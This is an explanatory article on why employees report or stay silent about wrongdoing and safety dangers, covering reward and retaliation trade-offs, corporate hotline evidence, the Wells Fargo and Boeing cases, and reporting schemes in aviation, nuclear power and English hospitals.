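# Incentives for whistleblowing inside high-stakes organisations, and why market-based reporting is rare

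## What is internal whistleblowing, and why do people stay silent?

Whistleblowing is the reporting of wrongdoing or danger by a current or former worker at the organisation responsible. The word took on this sense in the early 1970s. Most researchers still use Janet Near and Marcia Miceli's 1985 definition, in which members of an organisation disclose "illegal, immoral, or illegitimate practices" to people who may be able to act. Outsiders find many such practices hard to detect. Nurses, accountants and engineers come across them in their ordinary work, but many say nothing. Governments and companies have tried to encourage reporting with hotlines, legal protection and cash. Economists and lawyers have proposed less familiar methods, such as sealed reports and betting markets.

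Internal whistleblowing means telling someone inside the organisation who has the power to act, such as a line manager, a compliance officer or the board. External whistleblowing means taking the same information to an outsider, such as a regulator, a court or a journalist. *Whistleblowing and Freedom of Expression in Working Life* (Lewis, Trygstad and Vandekerckhove, 2026) treats the regulator as a middle step between telling the boss and telling the public. A few scholars reserve the word "whistleblower" for people who suffered for speaking, but that would exclude everyone whose report was handled well.

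A report of misconduct alleges that somebody broke a law or a company rule, while a safety concern is a belief that something is dangerous, whether or not anyone broke a rule. Lewis and colleagues begin with Henrik Ibsen's play *An Enemy of the People* (1882), in which Dr Stockmann discovers that the town's new baths, its main source of income, are contaminated. He would have a danger to report even if every permit were in order. This distinction matters when designing schemes, because a programme that pays whistleblowers a share of a fine pays nothing if there is no offence, and a law that covers only reports of lawbreaking does not protect someone like Stockmann.

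The recipient of a confidential report knows who wrote it and promises to protect that person's identity, whereas the recipient of an anonymous report doesn't know who wrote it. Confidentiality can fail even when the recipient keeps the promise. In *Whistleblowing as a protracted process*, Vandekerckhove and Phillips (2017) studied 868 people who had raised a concern at work and then called a British charity's advice line in 2009 and 2010. Most of those who used a confidential channel, such as internal audit or a hotline, had already told someone else about the concern, usually a manager. That person could then guess who had made the report.

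Retaliation is any harm that an employer or colleagues do to someone for reporting, from dismissal, demotion and lost pay to shunning. People who report often say they have suffered it. The Institute of Business Ethics surveyed 12,000 employees in 16 countries, and 46% of those who had raised a concern said they had suffered retaliation or some personal disadvantage (*Bullying and sexual harassment go unreported as employees fear retaliation*, 2024). Jaeger reports the same percentage from the global surveys that the Ethics & Compliance Initiative, an industry association, published in 2020 and 2023.

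Reward programmes try to offset that risk by paying people whose information leads to a penalty or a recovery, usually with a share of the proceeds. The best known is run by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a financial regulator. When the SEC orders more than $1 million in sanctions, it can pay 10% to 30% of the money it collects, according to its *Whistleblower Actions During Government Shutdown*.

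In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum, say $1, if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. People who know something about the event can profit by trading, so the price serves as an estimate of the event's probability.

### The choice to report

The simplest account of the decision is a comparison of gains and losses. An employee reports if

*M* + *H* + *pA* > *qL*

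where *M* is the moral satisfaction of having spoken, *H* is the value the employee puts on the harm that the report is likely to avert, *p* is the chance of a reward and *A* its size, *q* is the chance of retaliation and *L* the loss it would bring. *H* already contains a probability, since a report that nobody acts on averts nothing.

Moral considerations aside, if a manager faces a 20% chance of retaliation that would cost $500,000 in pay and prospects, the expected cost is 0.20 × $500,000 = $100,000. A 5% chance of a $2 million award would offset this (0.05 × $2 million = $100,000). Cutting the chance of retaliation to 10% would help the manager as much as raising the award to $3 million, since either change is worth $50,000.

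Few people would feel indifferent at that break-even point, though. If the award and the retaliation are independent, the manager has a 19% chance of taking the loss with no award and only a 4% chance of collecting the award unharmed. Anyone who minds losing half a million dollars more than they would enjoy a small chance at two million will want better odds, or will need *M* and *H* to make up the difference. A wronged employee also can't count on the courts to reduce *L* afterwards. In *Whistleblowing Effectiveness Review*, Paterson summarises research that the British government published in July 2025, which found that only about 4% of whistleblowing claims succeed at employment tribunals and that claimants' legal costs can run to tens or hundreds of thousands of pounds.

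Vandekerckhove and Phillips object to treating the choice as a single calculation. They draw on earlier interviews with more than 200 American whistleblowers, many of whom became whistleblowers "almost by accident". They told a manager about a problem, expected the manager to fix it, and almost never foresaw what followed. In the British data, 56% raised their concern more than once. The comparison is still useful, but people seem to make it several times, and the first time many of them put *q* close to zero because they do not think of themselves as whistleblowers. Their manager already knows who they are by the time they raise that estimate.

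### Other reasons for silence

Estimates of how many witnesses stay silent vary by source. Lewis and colleagues cite a review of studies from several countries in which roughly half of those who saw wrongdoing reported it, and Norwegian surveys over ten years found a similar share. The Institute of Business Ethics found a higher rate, 64%. People's predictions about whether they would report are a poor guide to what they do. In *When Retaliation Silences Speak-Up Culture*, Ethisphere reports that more than 85% of employees say they would report misconduct, but fewer than half of those who see it do so. Ethisphere sells services to corporate ethics departments, so its figures call for some caution.

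The belief that nothing will change deters about as many people as fear does. In the Institute of Business Ethics survey, 34% said the risk to their job was a deterrent, and the same share cited doubt that the organisation would take corrective action. Futility counts twice in the formula, because a report that goes nowhere averts no harm and earns no award. The belief is often well founded. "Nothing is done" was the most common outcome that Vandekerckhove and Phillips recorded, and only 16% of the advice-line callers they studied thought that their first attempt had led to a serious investigation. People whose employer fixed the problem had little reason to call, so the true figure is surely higher.

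People also stay silent because they are unsure what they saw. A clerk who notices an odd payment may not know whether it is a bribe or a legitimate transaction that a colleague could easily explain. This doubt is a bigger obstacle to reporting safety concerns than misconduct, because there may be no rule to judge the facts by and another engineer may honestly interpret the same test result differently.

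When several colleagues see the same problem, each can hope that someone else will report it, because only the person who speaks up suffers for it. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose that each witness cares twice as much about the problem being reported as about avoiding the harm of reporting it, and that each decides independently, with the same chance of speaking. In equilibrium, two witnesses both stay silent 25% of the time, whereas ten witnesses all stay silent about 46% of the time. A danger that a whole team knows about can therefore be less likely to reach senior management than one that only two people know about. Silence becomes more likely still when colleagues misread one another. Van Portfliet and Phillips, in a chapter of Kierans, Lewis and Vandekerckhove (2021), *Selected papers from the International Whistleblowing Research Network conference at Maynooth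 University*, describe research in which employees privately supported colleagues who had spoken up but shunned them in public, apparently because they thought that others disapproved.

Loyalty can lead employees to speak up or to stay silent. The economist Albert Hirschman argued that loyal members of a failing organisation tend to complain, while the less loyal leave. Lewis and colleagues point out that the effect depends on whom employees are loyal to, and those loyal to the people responsible for the wrongdoing may well stay silent. The evidence on long service, a rough proxy for loyalty, is mixed. Near and Miceli concluded from three decades of research that whistleblowers tend to be older and long-serving, but in the Institute of Business Ethics survey 70% of witnesses under 35 spoke up, against 54% of those aged 55 and over. Senior people also stay silent. In EY's *Global Integrity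 Report*, 43% of board members admitted they had had concerns about misconduct in the previous two years that they chose not to report, against 19% of employees.

### Who hears first, and what whistleblowers want

Most people who report wrongdoing start within their organisation. Of the 1,516 separate reports in the British data, 81% went to someone in the organisation. Line managers heard 52% of first reports and higher management another 22%. Even people who later receive money from a regulator have usually tried their employer. About 60% of those who received SEC awards in fiscal 2021 were current or former insiders, according to the National Law Review, and more than 75% of these had raised the matter internally or understood that a supervisor or compliance officer already knew. However, the law firm Cleary Gottlieb noted in *Record-Breaking Year for Whistleblowers Suggests Disconnect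 in Internal Reporting* (2022) that the share of successful insiders who skipped internal reporting was higher than before.

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) provides the most detailed recent evidence on motives, and uses it to recommend a design for a government office that would take tips about AI companies. Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers, covering 1978 to 2020 and 15 industries. They spent an hour and a half to three hours on each case, using interviews and press reports. Half of the whistleblowers first reported internally, but at least 83% made their last report externally.

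| Present in the case | Share of 30 cases (at least) |
|---|---|
| *Wanted:* to do right (moral motive) | 87% |
| *Wanted:* to settle a grudge | 33% |
| *Wanted:* money | 27% |
| *Wanted:* protection or anonymity | 27% |
| *Feared:* social cost | 47% |
| *Feared:* retaliation | 43% |
| *Feared:* that nobody would act | 40% |

The figures are minimums because Beri and Baker left a field blank when the sources gave too little information. Fear of retaliation, for instance, could have been present in as many as 83% of cases. The fear was reasonable, because 57% to 67% of the 30 suffered retaliation and at least 20% lost their jobs unjustly.

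The sample includes only people who spoke up and became well known for it, and nobody whose fear outweighed their conscience, so the top row can't show that conscience matters far more than money. Only four of the 30 used a legal process that could have paid them anything, but money figured in eight cases, sometimes as a payoff expected from the whistleblower's own organisation. The selection also explains why only 13% sought anonymity, since anonymous informants rarely become famous, and why 90% or more knew the full scope of the wrongdoing, since people who know less presumably stay silent more often or aren't written about. The moral finding does have some outside support. Beri and Baker cite a study of pharmaceutical whistleblowers who also ranked integrity, justice and altruism first, though they had filed lawsuits that could earn them a share of the recovery.

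### Missed problems and false accusations

Any reporting scheme can fail because a real problem goes unreported or ignored, or because a report accuses someone who did nothing wrong. Protect, the charity whose advice line supplied the British data, quotes an estimate in its *Impact Report 2025* (2026) that whistleblowing failures in a handful of scandals cost the UK government at least £426 million. One of the scandals was the case of Lucy Letby, a nurse convicted in 2023 of murdering babies in her care. No comparable figure exists for false accusations, partly because researchers can seldom tell which reports were mistaken. Vandekerckhove and Phillips did not try to identify them. Many false accusations must be honest errors by people who had good grounds for suspicion.

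Making it easier to report reduces the number of missed problems but usually increases the number of false accusations. In an invented example, 1,000 employees each suspect a problem, and 50 of them are right. A scheme that requires a signature and documents might draw reports from 15 of the 50 and from 10 of the other 950, so it would miss 35 problems and produce 10 false accusations. An anonymous scheme with a cash prize might draw reports from 40 of the 50 and from 190 of the others. It would miss only 10 problems, but more than four in five of its reports would be wrong.

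Whether that is a good bargain depends on how reports are handled. Beri and Baker argue that the number of false tips matters much less than how often they lead to penalties. If that happens often enough, a company can expect a fine whether or not it obeys the law, and it loses a reason to obey. But if an office guards against this by ignoring most tips, people with true ones have less to gain from reporting and stop sending them. Separating true tips from false ones also takes staff. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in fiscal 2024 and made awards to 47 people, and critics cited by Beri and Baker put the team that reads the tips at 30 to 50. Quick sorting is also less useful for safety concerns than for fraud, because investigators may be unable to tell who was right until the accident either happens or doesn't.

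Reporting systems differ in who receives the information, who judges it and who pays. When an employer runs its own hotline, it does all three. Legislators can add outside pressure, and *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the main American forms: rules against retaliation, a private right to sue, and money for those who report. An information escrow is a third party that holds a report sealed until a set condition is met, such as a second report about the same person, so that nobody has to come forward alone.

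In market-based reporting schemes, people profit from revealing information by trading, betting or selling it, and no official decides the award. A company might open a prediction market to its own staff on whether a product will pass a safety test, or an outside exchange might let anyone trade on the same question. An insider can trade without having to persuade a manager or a regulator of anything. But observers learn much less from a price than from a hotline caller, who can name the faulty valve and the date of the test. If the price dropped from 80 cents to 30, they would learn only that somebody had begun to doubt the product would pass.

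## Do company hotlines find misconduct?

Companies learn about much of their own misconduct from tips. Soltes (2018), in *The Difficulty of Being Good*, cites an Association of Certified Fraud Examiners finding that tips exposed nearly 40% of fraud cases. Frauds exposed by tips had typically lasted 17 months, compared with 24 months for those found by external auditors and 36 for those found by law enforcement. But a tip can also be made directly to a manager, so these figures don't measure how much hotlines contribute.

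A hotline is a phone number, web form or email address that collects reports in one place. It gives employees an alternative to their line manager, who may be the person they want to report.

### What the law requires

Section 301 of the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 applies to companies listed on a stock exchange. It requires each company's audit committee, the directors who oversee its accounts, to have a procedure for handling complaints about accounting and auditing. Employees must be able to make "confidential, anonymous" submissions, a phrase that does not distinguish confidentiality from anonymity.

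Companies also have a legal reason to set up a hotline, because prosecutors consider whether a company has one when they decide on charges. Soltes notes that an effective compliance programme can cut a fine by as much as 95%. But regulators have given little guidance on how to build a hotline, and neither they nor auditors usually check that it works. A company can therefore hope for some of the legal benefit even if its hotline barely works.

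The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 applies more widely. Employers with 50 or more staff must set up an internal reporting channel, as U4, an anti-corruption research centre, explains. They must acknowledge a report within seven days and, within three months of that acknowledgement, tell the reporter what they have done or plan to do, and why. Member states decide whether employers must accept anonymous reports.

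### The path of a report

Suppose an accounts clerk suspects that her finance director is recording sales before customers have agreed to buy. She reports it anonymously through a web form. An outside contractor probably runs the form, since more than 90% of the companies Soltes examined had outsourced their hotlines. She gets a code to log back in and answer questions. If the finance director controlled how reports were received, he could try to identify her. Even if he never sees her report, he may be able to guess who sent it when only two or three people have seen the ledger.

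Someone at the company then triages the report, deciding how serious it is and which department should handle it, such as legal, internal audit, human resources or workplace safety. An accused manager who controls triage can relabel a fraud as a personal dispute or a routine accounting question. He may not need to say anything obviously false. When Soltes asked companies about a supervisor who told staff to hold back invoices, some replied that this could be financial fraud, and others that it was ordinary cash management.

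The choice of investigator matters just as much. The finance director would prefer the case to go to someone who reports to him. It can also reach the wrong person by accident. Pari Center's *About That Confidential Employee Hotline* lists ways investigations go wrong. In one, an audit committee member passes a case to the company's top lawyer without realising that the lawyer has a conflict of interest. In another, a department insists on taking over a case and then fails to investigate it properly.

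The investigator has to reach a finding, and powerful people can interfere with that too. The Pari Center's examples include a chief executive or finance chief who orders the compliance officer to stop, and a business head who disparages the investigation at a staff meeting, which discourages witnesses. Neglect can do similar damage. ADT, an American home-security company, received more than 100 fraud allegations a year on its hotline, but before 2014 nobody investigated them adequately. One of its audit managers later found more than seven calls over two years about a single theft scheme. The company lost more than $100,000, and he estimated that acting on the first call might have limited the loss to $7,000.

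A clerk who reports a manager may never learn the result. Soltes found that companies usually withhold it, even when they have dismissed someone, because they worry about privacy and lawsuits. This helps a guilty manager who controls the reply, because the clerk can't tell whether a proper investigation cleared the manager or nobody read the report. Withholding results also strengthens the belief that reporting is futile. The EU's three-month deadline for feedback should help, though an employer could probably meet it with a few vague lines.

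Finally, directors in practice see what staff choose to send them, even though Section 301 makes the audit committee responsible for accounting complaints. That responsibility should in principle give complaints a route around the executives. But an accused executive who controls what the directors receive can leave a case out, or present twenty similar cases as unrelated.

### Testing the hotlines

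Soltes, a professor at Harvard Business School, tested the early part of this path on a random sample of 250 large and medium-sized American companies. Over two months, he sent nearly all of them four enquiries about bribery, manipulated accounts, harassment and discrimination. Each described a situation and asked what to do, so that a working hotline would have to reply. In the bribery enquiry, a city council member who might later vote on the company's zoning wanted to use its car park for his child's school. Soltes checked for answers after about two weeks, not counting automatic replies. He also called the companies' phone lines and followed their web links.

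One-fifth of the companies had at least one obstacle to reporting, such as a disconnected phone line, an email address that bounced or a link to the wrong page. Some obstacles compromised anonymity. One company's supposedly anonymous address accepted email only from staff accounts that identified the sender. At another, an employee told Soltes that he had the wrong number, then used caller ID to call him back and offer to take his anonymous report. The true rate may be higher, because Soltes could not test the 19 companies that kept their hotline details behind a staff login.

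*Paper Versus Practice* (Soltes, 2020), the published version of the study, reports that about 90% of the companies that could be reached replied in time. The quality of the replies was less reassuring. When asked about the car park, 46 companies gave a definite answer without asking for more facts, and they split almost evenly between yes and no.

Soltes also read the companies' codes of conduct and found that 13% discouraged anonymous reports, for example by urging people to identify themselves. Companies with a higher number of recent regulatory violations were more likely to do so. The predicted rate was 10% for a company with one violation and 17% for a company with three. These companies may simply want to resolve cases faster, which is easier when investigators know whom to question, but people who identify themselves take a greater risk.

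The test shows that most large companies answer their hotlines. It can't measure how well they investigate, because Soltes accused no one by name and didn't supply further details when companies asked for them. The clerk's report about the finance director would be a much harder test, since a compliance officer loses nothing by answering a question about a car park.

### Who reports, and how many reports hold up

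The largest collection of current figures is NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026), which covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025. North America accounted for 82% of the reports. NAVEX sells hotlines, so it has a commercial interest in showing that they work.

| Measure, 2025 | Median organisation |
|---|---|
| Reports per 100 employees | 1.65 |
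| Share of reports that are anonymous | 55% |
| Share substantiated, all reports | 44% |
| Share substantiated, named reports | 50% |
| Share substantiated, anonymous reports | 34% |
| Time to close a case | 28 days |

Safecall (2026), another hotline vendor, found a similar share of cases were anonymous, 56%. But NAVEX's 55% is the rate at the median organisation, and the share of all reports that are anonymous is much lower. Weighting NAVEX's rate for each type of complaint by how common that type is gives roughly three in ten. Large employers, which receive many of the reports, tend to have lower rates of anonymity, and people who report in person or by any route besides the phone line and web form are hardly ever anonymous.

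A substantiated report is one that the employer judged at least partly correct, so the 44% doesn't measure how many reports were true. An employer can reject a true report because the evidence was hidden or the investigator didn't look very hard. NAVEX also leaves out cases that ended for lack of information, which probably raises the rate for anonymous reports most. Even so, anonymous reports are substantiated often enough that a company would lose a lot by ignoring them.

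Employers substantiated complaints of retaliation far less often, in only 16% of cases. Retaliation is hard to prove, since a manager can usually find another reason for a bad review, and some of the complaints must be mistaken. But the employer is also judging whether its own managers broke the promise not to retaliate, which people rely on when they use the hotline, and a finding against those managers could help the reporter sue.

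Few hotline reports concern the accounting fraud that Congress had in mind. In 2025, 2.3% of reports were about accounting and auditing, while 48% were about workplace conduct, such as rudeness, harassment and discrimination. Another 6.6% concerned health and safety, and 0.7% concerned product quality and safety. Employers substantiated about two-thirds of the reports in each of these two safety categories. Airlines and hospitals gather many of their hazard reports through separate systems designed to avoid punishing people for honest mistakes.

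### Why more reports can be good news

Many executives would like their hotline to receive no reports, according to an article published by NAVEX. A company can easily achieve this by not telling staff that the hotline exists. The number of reports depends on both how many problems there are and what share of them people report. A company with 200 problems whose staff report 5% of them receives 10 reports, while a company with 100 problems whose staff report 30% receives 30. Judged by the number of reports, the second company looks three times worse, even though it has half as many problems.

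Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million internal reports, obtained from a hotline provider, covering more than 1,000 listed American companies. They measured how actively each company used its system, for example by the number of reports and how much information they contained. Companies with more active systems later faced fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits.

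In *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), a summary of an earlier draft, Stubben and Welch reported that an increase of one standard deviation in hotline use was associated with 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 8.9% less paid in settlements the next year. That increase is roughly the gap between an average company and one with a distinctly busy hotline. Over three years, there were 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% less was paid in settlements. They found no sign that active hotlines led to more reports to regulators.

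Companies with serious problems should have both more reports and more lawsuits, which would bias the comparison against heavily used hotlines. Stubben and Welch still found fewer lawsuits at companies with more reports, and they suggest that reports let managers deal with problems before anyone sues.

Good management is another possible explanation, and a harder one to rule out. Managers who publicise a hotline and answer it may also pay people properly and keep honest books, and their company would then face fewer lawsuits even if nobody ever called. The draft gives some reason to suspect this, since active users were more profitable, and companies with weak governance or signs of manipulated earnings used their hotlines less. Researchers can adjust for profits and age, but it is much harder to adjust for whether the chief executive wants to hear bad news. Settling this would take something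 like random assignment of hotlines to companies, which Stubben and Welch didn't have. Fewer lawsuits don't necessarily mean less misconduct either, since a company that hears of a problem early can settle it quietly. Hotlines probably help somewhat, but I wouldn't rely on the 20% figure to measure how much.

### Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, set such high sales targets that many branch employees opened accounts customers had not asked for. In September 2016 the bank paid $185 million in penalties and acknowledged that it had fired about 5,300 employees over the practice. Some former employees then said publicly that they had tried to stop it.

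Bill Bado, a Wells Fargo banker in Pennsylvania, refused orders to open phony accounts. He told CNNMoney (2016) that he called the ethics hotline and emailed human resources in September 2013. The bank fired him eight days after the email. Its stated reason was lateness, according to Newser. Several other former employees told CNNMoney similar stories. Birinder Kaur Shankar, a sales representative in Colorado, complained to the hotline about managers who pressed staff to open unauthorised accounts. The bank fired her too, and in July 2014 she filed a retaliation complaint with the Labor Department, according to Fortune (2016). Workers interviewed for *Fired Wells Fargo Employees Allege Attempts To Blow The Whistle* (Arnold, 2016) said the bank had also badly damaged their careers.

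These accounts come from people in dispute with a former employer, and the bank may have had other grounds in some cases. But the accounts are similar, and eight days is a short time. The wider dispute over unfair dismissals also lasted for years. In 2019 a federal banking regulator told the bank's human resources department to address thousands of complaints from people who said it had wrongly fired them in connection with the fake accounts, as Smith (2019) reported in *Regulator Criticizes Wells Fargo's HR in Wake of Phony Accounts*.

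Soltes writes that Wells Fargo's officers took no steps after numerous hotline calls about fake accounts. The independent directors' *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) suggests a different failure. The bank did investigate, but it punished junior staff one at a time, while senior managers blamed bad employees and left the sales targets largely intact. Allegations of sales misconduct rose fairly steadily from 2007 to late 2013, as did the number of people who left or lost their jobs over it. Such a system could have looked successful if judged by the share of allegations it upheld.

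Carrie Tolstedt ran the retail division whose targets were causing the trouble, and the directors found that she and her risk officer had impeded escalation and kept the number of dismissals from the board. Tolstedt declined to be interviewed, and the directors thought she had probably wanted freedom to fix the problem on her own terms. They learned only from the settlements of September 2016 that the bank had fired about 5,300 people. The directors had an interest in blaming people below them, particularly as they accept that the board had known since 2014 that sales practices were a notable risk.

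Managers also had evidence that didn't come from hotline calls. Customers put money into about 90% of new accounts in 2005 but fewer than 80% in 2012, which suggested that more customers were getting accounts they didn't want. The share had passed 95% by 2016, after the bank eased its sales goals and began to police sales practices more closely.

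## How do aviation, nuclear power and hospitals collect safety reports?

Many problems in aviation are honest mistakes, such as misreading an instruction or flying at the wrong altitude. The person who made the mistake usually knows most about it, but a pilot who admits one risks a fine or a suspended licence. Since the 1970s the US government has collected reports of these mistakes by offering a limited promise not to punish rather than money. Nuclear regulators and English hospitals don't pay for reports either, and they try to protect people who report mainly from their employers.

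### Aviation: a neutral recipient and a waived penalty

On 1 December 1974 the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early on the approach to Dulles airport near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That crew reported it to their airline, which warned its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

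The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme in April 1975. On an early version of its form, the FAA promised not to discipline people who reported an incident within five days, but they were still confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences. The FAA decided it would learn more if someone else received the reports. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since April 1976.

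The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the current rules. A pilot who climbs past her assigned altitude by mistake can file a report online or by post, with her name and contact details on a separate strip. NASA staff first check whether the report describes a crime or an accident. If it does, they send it to the FAA and to either the Justice Department or the accident investigators, with her name still attached. Otherwise, an analyst may contact her with questions. NASA then stamps the strip with the date, returns it to her and keeps no copy. Analysts also delete anything else that could identify her or the people she mentioned, which makes the report anonymous. The FAA said in 2021 that NASA had never breached reporters' confidentiality.

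The returned strip is the pilot's proof that she filed. If the FAA learns of her mistake from another source, such as a controller, it can still record a violation against her. But it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she meets these conditions:

- She filed within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when she knew or should have known about it.
- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
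- The FAA has not found her in violation of its rules in the previous five years.

Because the finding itself stands, a pilot who benefits from the waiver once probably can't use it again for five years.

Most whistleblowers risk punishment by reporting, but a pilot who files an ASRS report reduces her risk. The FAA can't use the report against her, so filing doesn't make the agency more likely to catch her, and it removes the penalty if the agency does. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that the FAA will hear of her mistake from someone else and suspend her for 60 days, filing saves her an average of six days of suspension for perhaps half an hour's work. Filing is therefore in her interest even if she doesn't care about safety. The short deadline strengthens the incentive because she usually has to decide before she knows whether anyone noticed her mistake.

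However, the waiver doesn't benefit someone who reports their own mistake if nobody else could have detected it. It also doesn't benefit someone who reports a colleague for breaking a rule, since the person reporting has no penalty to escape. Immunity therefore encourages people to admit their own mistakes much more than to report other people's.

NASA generally receives more than 10,000 aviation safety reports a month, although it received only 8,846 in February 2026, about 69% of them from pilots. It has received over 2.3 million since 1976. Analysts do not verify the reports, according to NASA's *ASRS Database Online*. They look for hazards and pass them to organisations that can investigate. They have issued more than 8,150 alerts, roughly one for every 280 reports.

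NASA says that ASRS contributed considerably to the Sterile Cockpit Rule of 1981, which limits distraction by barring airline crews from unnecessary conversation and tasks during critical parts of a flight, such as take-off and landing. NASA calls the number of accidents prevented "unknowable". The accident rate can't show how much ASRS reports contributed to safety, because flying has become safer for many other reasons, including better aircraft and training.

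### Nuclear power: watching for fear of managers

American nuclear workers can take a concern to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors and other users of radioactive material. Unlike the FAA, the NRC receives these reports itself. It calls them allegations until it has established whether they are valid. Staff may send an inspector, ask the company for a response or, if they suspect a deliberate violation, bring in the agency's investigators.

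The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission received 261 allegations in 2024, according to its *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report*. Over five years, it substantiated about 22% of concerns about reactors and 47% of those about other users of radioactive material. Few allegations were anonymous.

Section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 protects nuclear workers from retaliation. The Labor Department can rule on a worker's complaint, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can take action against the company under its own rules. Before the NRC investigates, a worker must offer facts indicating that they raised a safety concern, that they were mistreated, that those responsible knew about the concern, and that the concern was at least part of the reason for the mistreatment. In 2024, 41% of retaliation complaints at reactors passed this test.

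By the end of April 2025, the NRC had not upheld any of the 2024 complaints, though most of those that warranted investigation were still open. Of those that had closed, 83% ended because the worker withdrew. Some of these workers may have found another remedy, and others may have given up. A nuclear worker can't count on the regulator to confirm retaliation quickly, and an investigation can take up to a year.

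The NRC also looks for signs that workers fear retaliation, without waiting for anyone to prove that it happened. It expects plants to maintain a "safety-conscious work environment", in which people feel free to raise safety concerns, and calls the opposite a "chilled work environment". One warning sign is an unusually high number of allegations to the NRC from people who work at the plant, since workers who trust their managers would normally go to them first. Heavy use of a company's own hotline can be a good sign, but a surge of reports to an outside regulator suggests that the internal channels have failed.

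The number of worker allegations that leads NRC staff to look more closely at a nuclear plant depends on the plant's size. At a site with two reactors, they do so if allegations exceed three times the national median, which was three per site in 2024. The Saint Lucie plant in Florida had 20 that year, up from four in 2023.

Inspectors interviewed 12 people from four departments at Saint Lucie, including engineering and maintenance. The interviewees said they felt free to raise concerns, although most were hesitant to use the plant's Employee Concerns Program, an internal alternative to telling a manager. Interviews with about 75 people in the operations department, which runs the reactors, revealed a much more serious problem that the 12 interviews had missed. The NRC concluded that senior managers' behaviour had created a chilled environment, and that most operators would not take a nuclear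 safety concern up their chain of command.

In March 2025 inspectors spoke to 29 people, most of them from operations, and found no new problems. Allegations about the plant from all outside sources fell from 21 in 2024 to three in 2025 and two in the first half of 2026, according to the NRC's *Reactor Allegations by CY Received*. The interviews make it less likely that allegations fell because workers had given up on the NRC too.

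The same method seems to have produced a false alarm at Quad Cities, a plant in Illinois. Workers there made 11 allegations in 2024, but the NRC spoke to 179 people and judged the environment adequate. The method can also miss plants where workers are too frightened to tell even the regulator, since those plants will have few allegations and look healthy.

### England's hospital guardians

Staff in England's National Health Service (NHS) who distrust their manager can go to a Freedom to Speak Up guardian, whom their employer appoints. The guardian presses the organisation to respond and makes sure that the person who spoke up hears what happened. A central body, the National Guardian's Office, trained and supported the guardians. The government created it on the recommendation of Sir Robert Francis, a lawyer who had reviewed how the NHS treated staff who spoke up, as Protect recounts.

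The number of cases rose from 7,087 in 2017/18 to 38,158 in 2024/25, then fell slightly. The table uses data from the National Guardian's Office's *Freedom to Speak Up Case Data* (2026) and starts in 2019/20, the first year with feedback from people who had used a guardian.

| Measure | 2019/20 | 2025/26 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 16,199 | 37,770 |
| Share anonymous | 12.6% | 12.4% |
| Share involving patient safety or quality | 23.0% | 17.5% |
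| Share involving harm for speaking up | 3.4% | 2.9% |
| Would speak up again (of those giving feedback) | 85.3% | 75.9% |

Patient safety cases rose from 3,732 to 6,618, but other complaints grew faster. In 2025/26, 41% of cases involved colleagues' attitudes or behaviour, and a similar share involved the safety or wellbeing of staff. Like company hotlines, this channel mostly receives complaints about working life.

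Guardians recorded harm for speaking up in 2.9% of cases, far below the rate in the Institute of Business Ethics survey. But many people probably contact a guardian before anyone has had time to retaliate, so the guardians' figure can't show how often retaliation eventually follows. Although the share who would speak up again has fallen, the share who said no was 2.8% in 2025/26, about the same as six years earlier. The share who didn't know more than doubled over that period, to 14.3%.

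The NHS Staff Survey also covers people who never contact a guardian. In 2025, 71.1% of staff said they felt safe raising concerns about unsafe clinical practice, but only 55.5% were confident that their organisation would address them (National Guardian's Office, *Annual Report April 2025*, 2026). The survey's overall score for speaking up fell to a five-year low, even though the number of guardians had grown from about 200 in 2017 to 1,519. Confidence might have fallen further without guardians, so this doesn't prove they were ineffective. But the results suggest that doubt that anyone will respond is now a bigger obstacle than fear. Guardians can't remove that doubt if hospital managers don't act on the concerns they pass on.

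The National Guardian's Office closed on 30 June 2026, after a government-commissioned review by Dr Penny Dash recommended moving its work elsewhere. NHS England, which oversees the health service in England, said in *The future of Freedom to Speak Up* that it would take over national data, guidance and support. Guardians remain, but their employers are now responsible for training them, and hospital inspectors will check the arrangements. The public register of guardians and the office's separate reviews of speaking up have ended.

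Guardians who need confidential advice must now ask NHS England, which has authority over their employers. The FAA, by contrast, gave its reports to NASA so that people would not have to confess to their regulator. Experts told the Health Service Journal (2026) that the change for guardians would have a "chilling effect". Some respondents to NHS England's consultation feared that guardians would hesitate to ask it for advice, though others welcomed the added authority. NHS England has promised to keep this support separate from its handling of whistleblowing cases, but it is too early to know whether guardians will trust that promise.

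### Boeing: a reporting system that staff doubted

Boeing had a formal reporting system that many of its staff did not trust. Congress ordered an outside review of Boeing's safety management in 2020, after two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people. An expert panel conducted more than 250 interviews and published 27 findings in 2024 in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*.

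Boeing's written safety procedures matched international and FAA frameworks, but people interviewed by an aviation safety panel questioned whether its reporting systems would ensure open communication and prevent retaliation. They included Boeing employees who do certification work for the FAA. Boeing had reorganised the management of these employees to make interference harder, but the panel found that managers could still retaliate through pay and the rankings that decide who is furloughed first. It also found that staff hesitated to report because managers had conflicts of interest, and that confusion about Boeing's safety programmes might discourage reports, according to ABC17 News' *Aviation safety panel finds Boeing culture included safety ‘gaps,’ fear of retaliation*.

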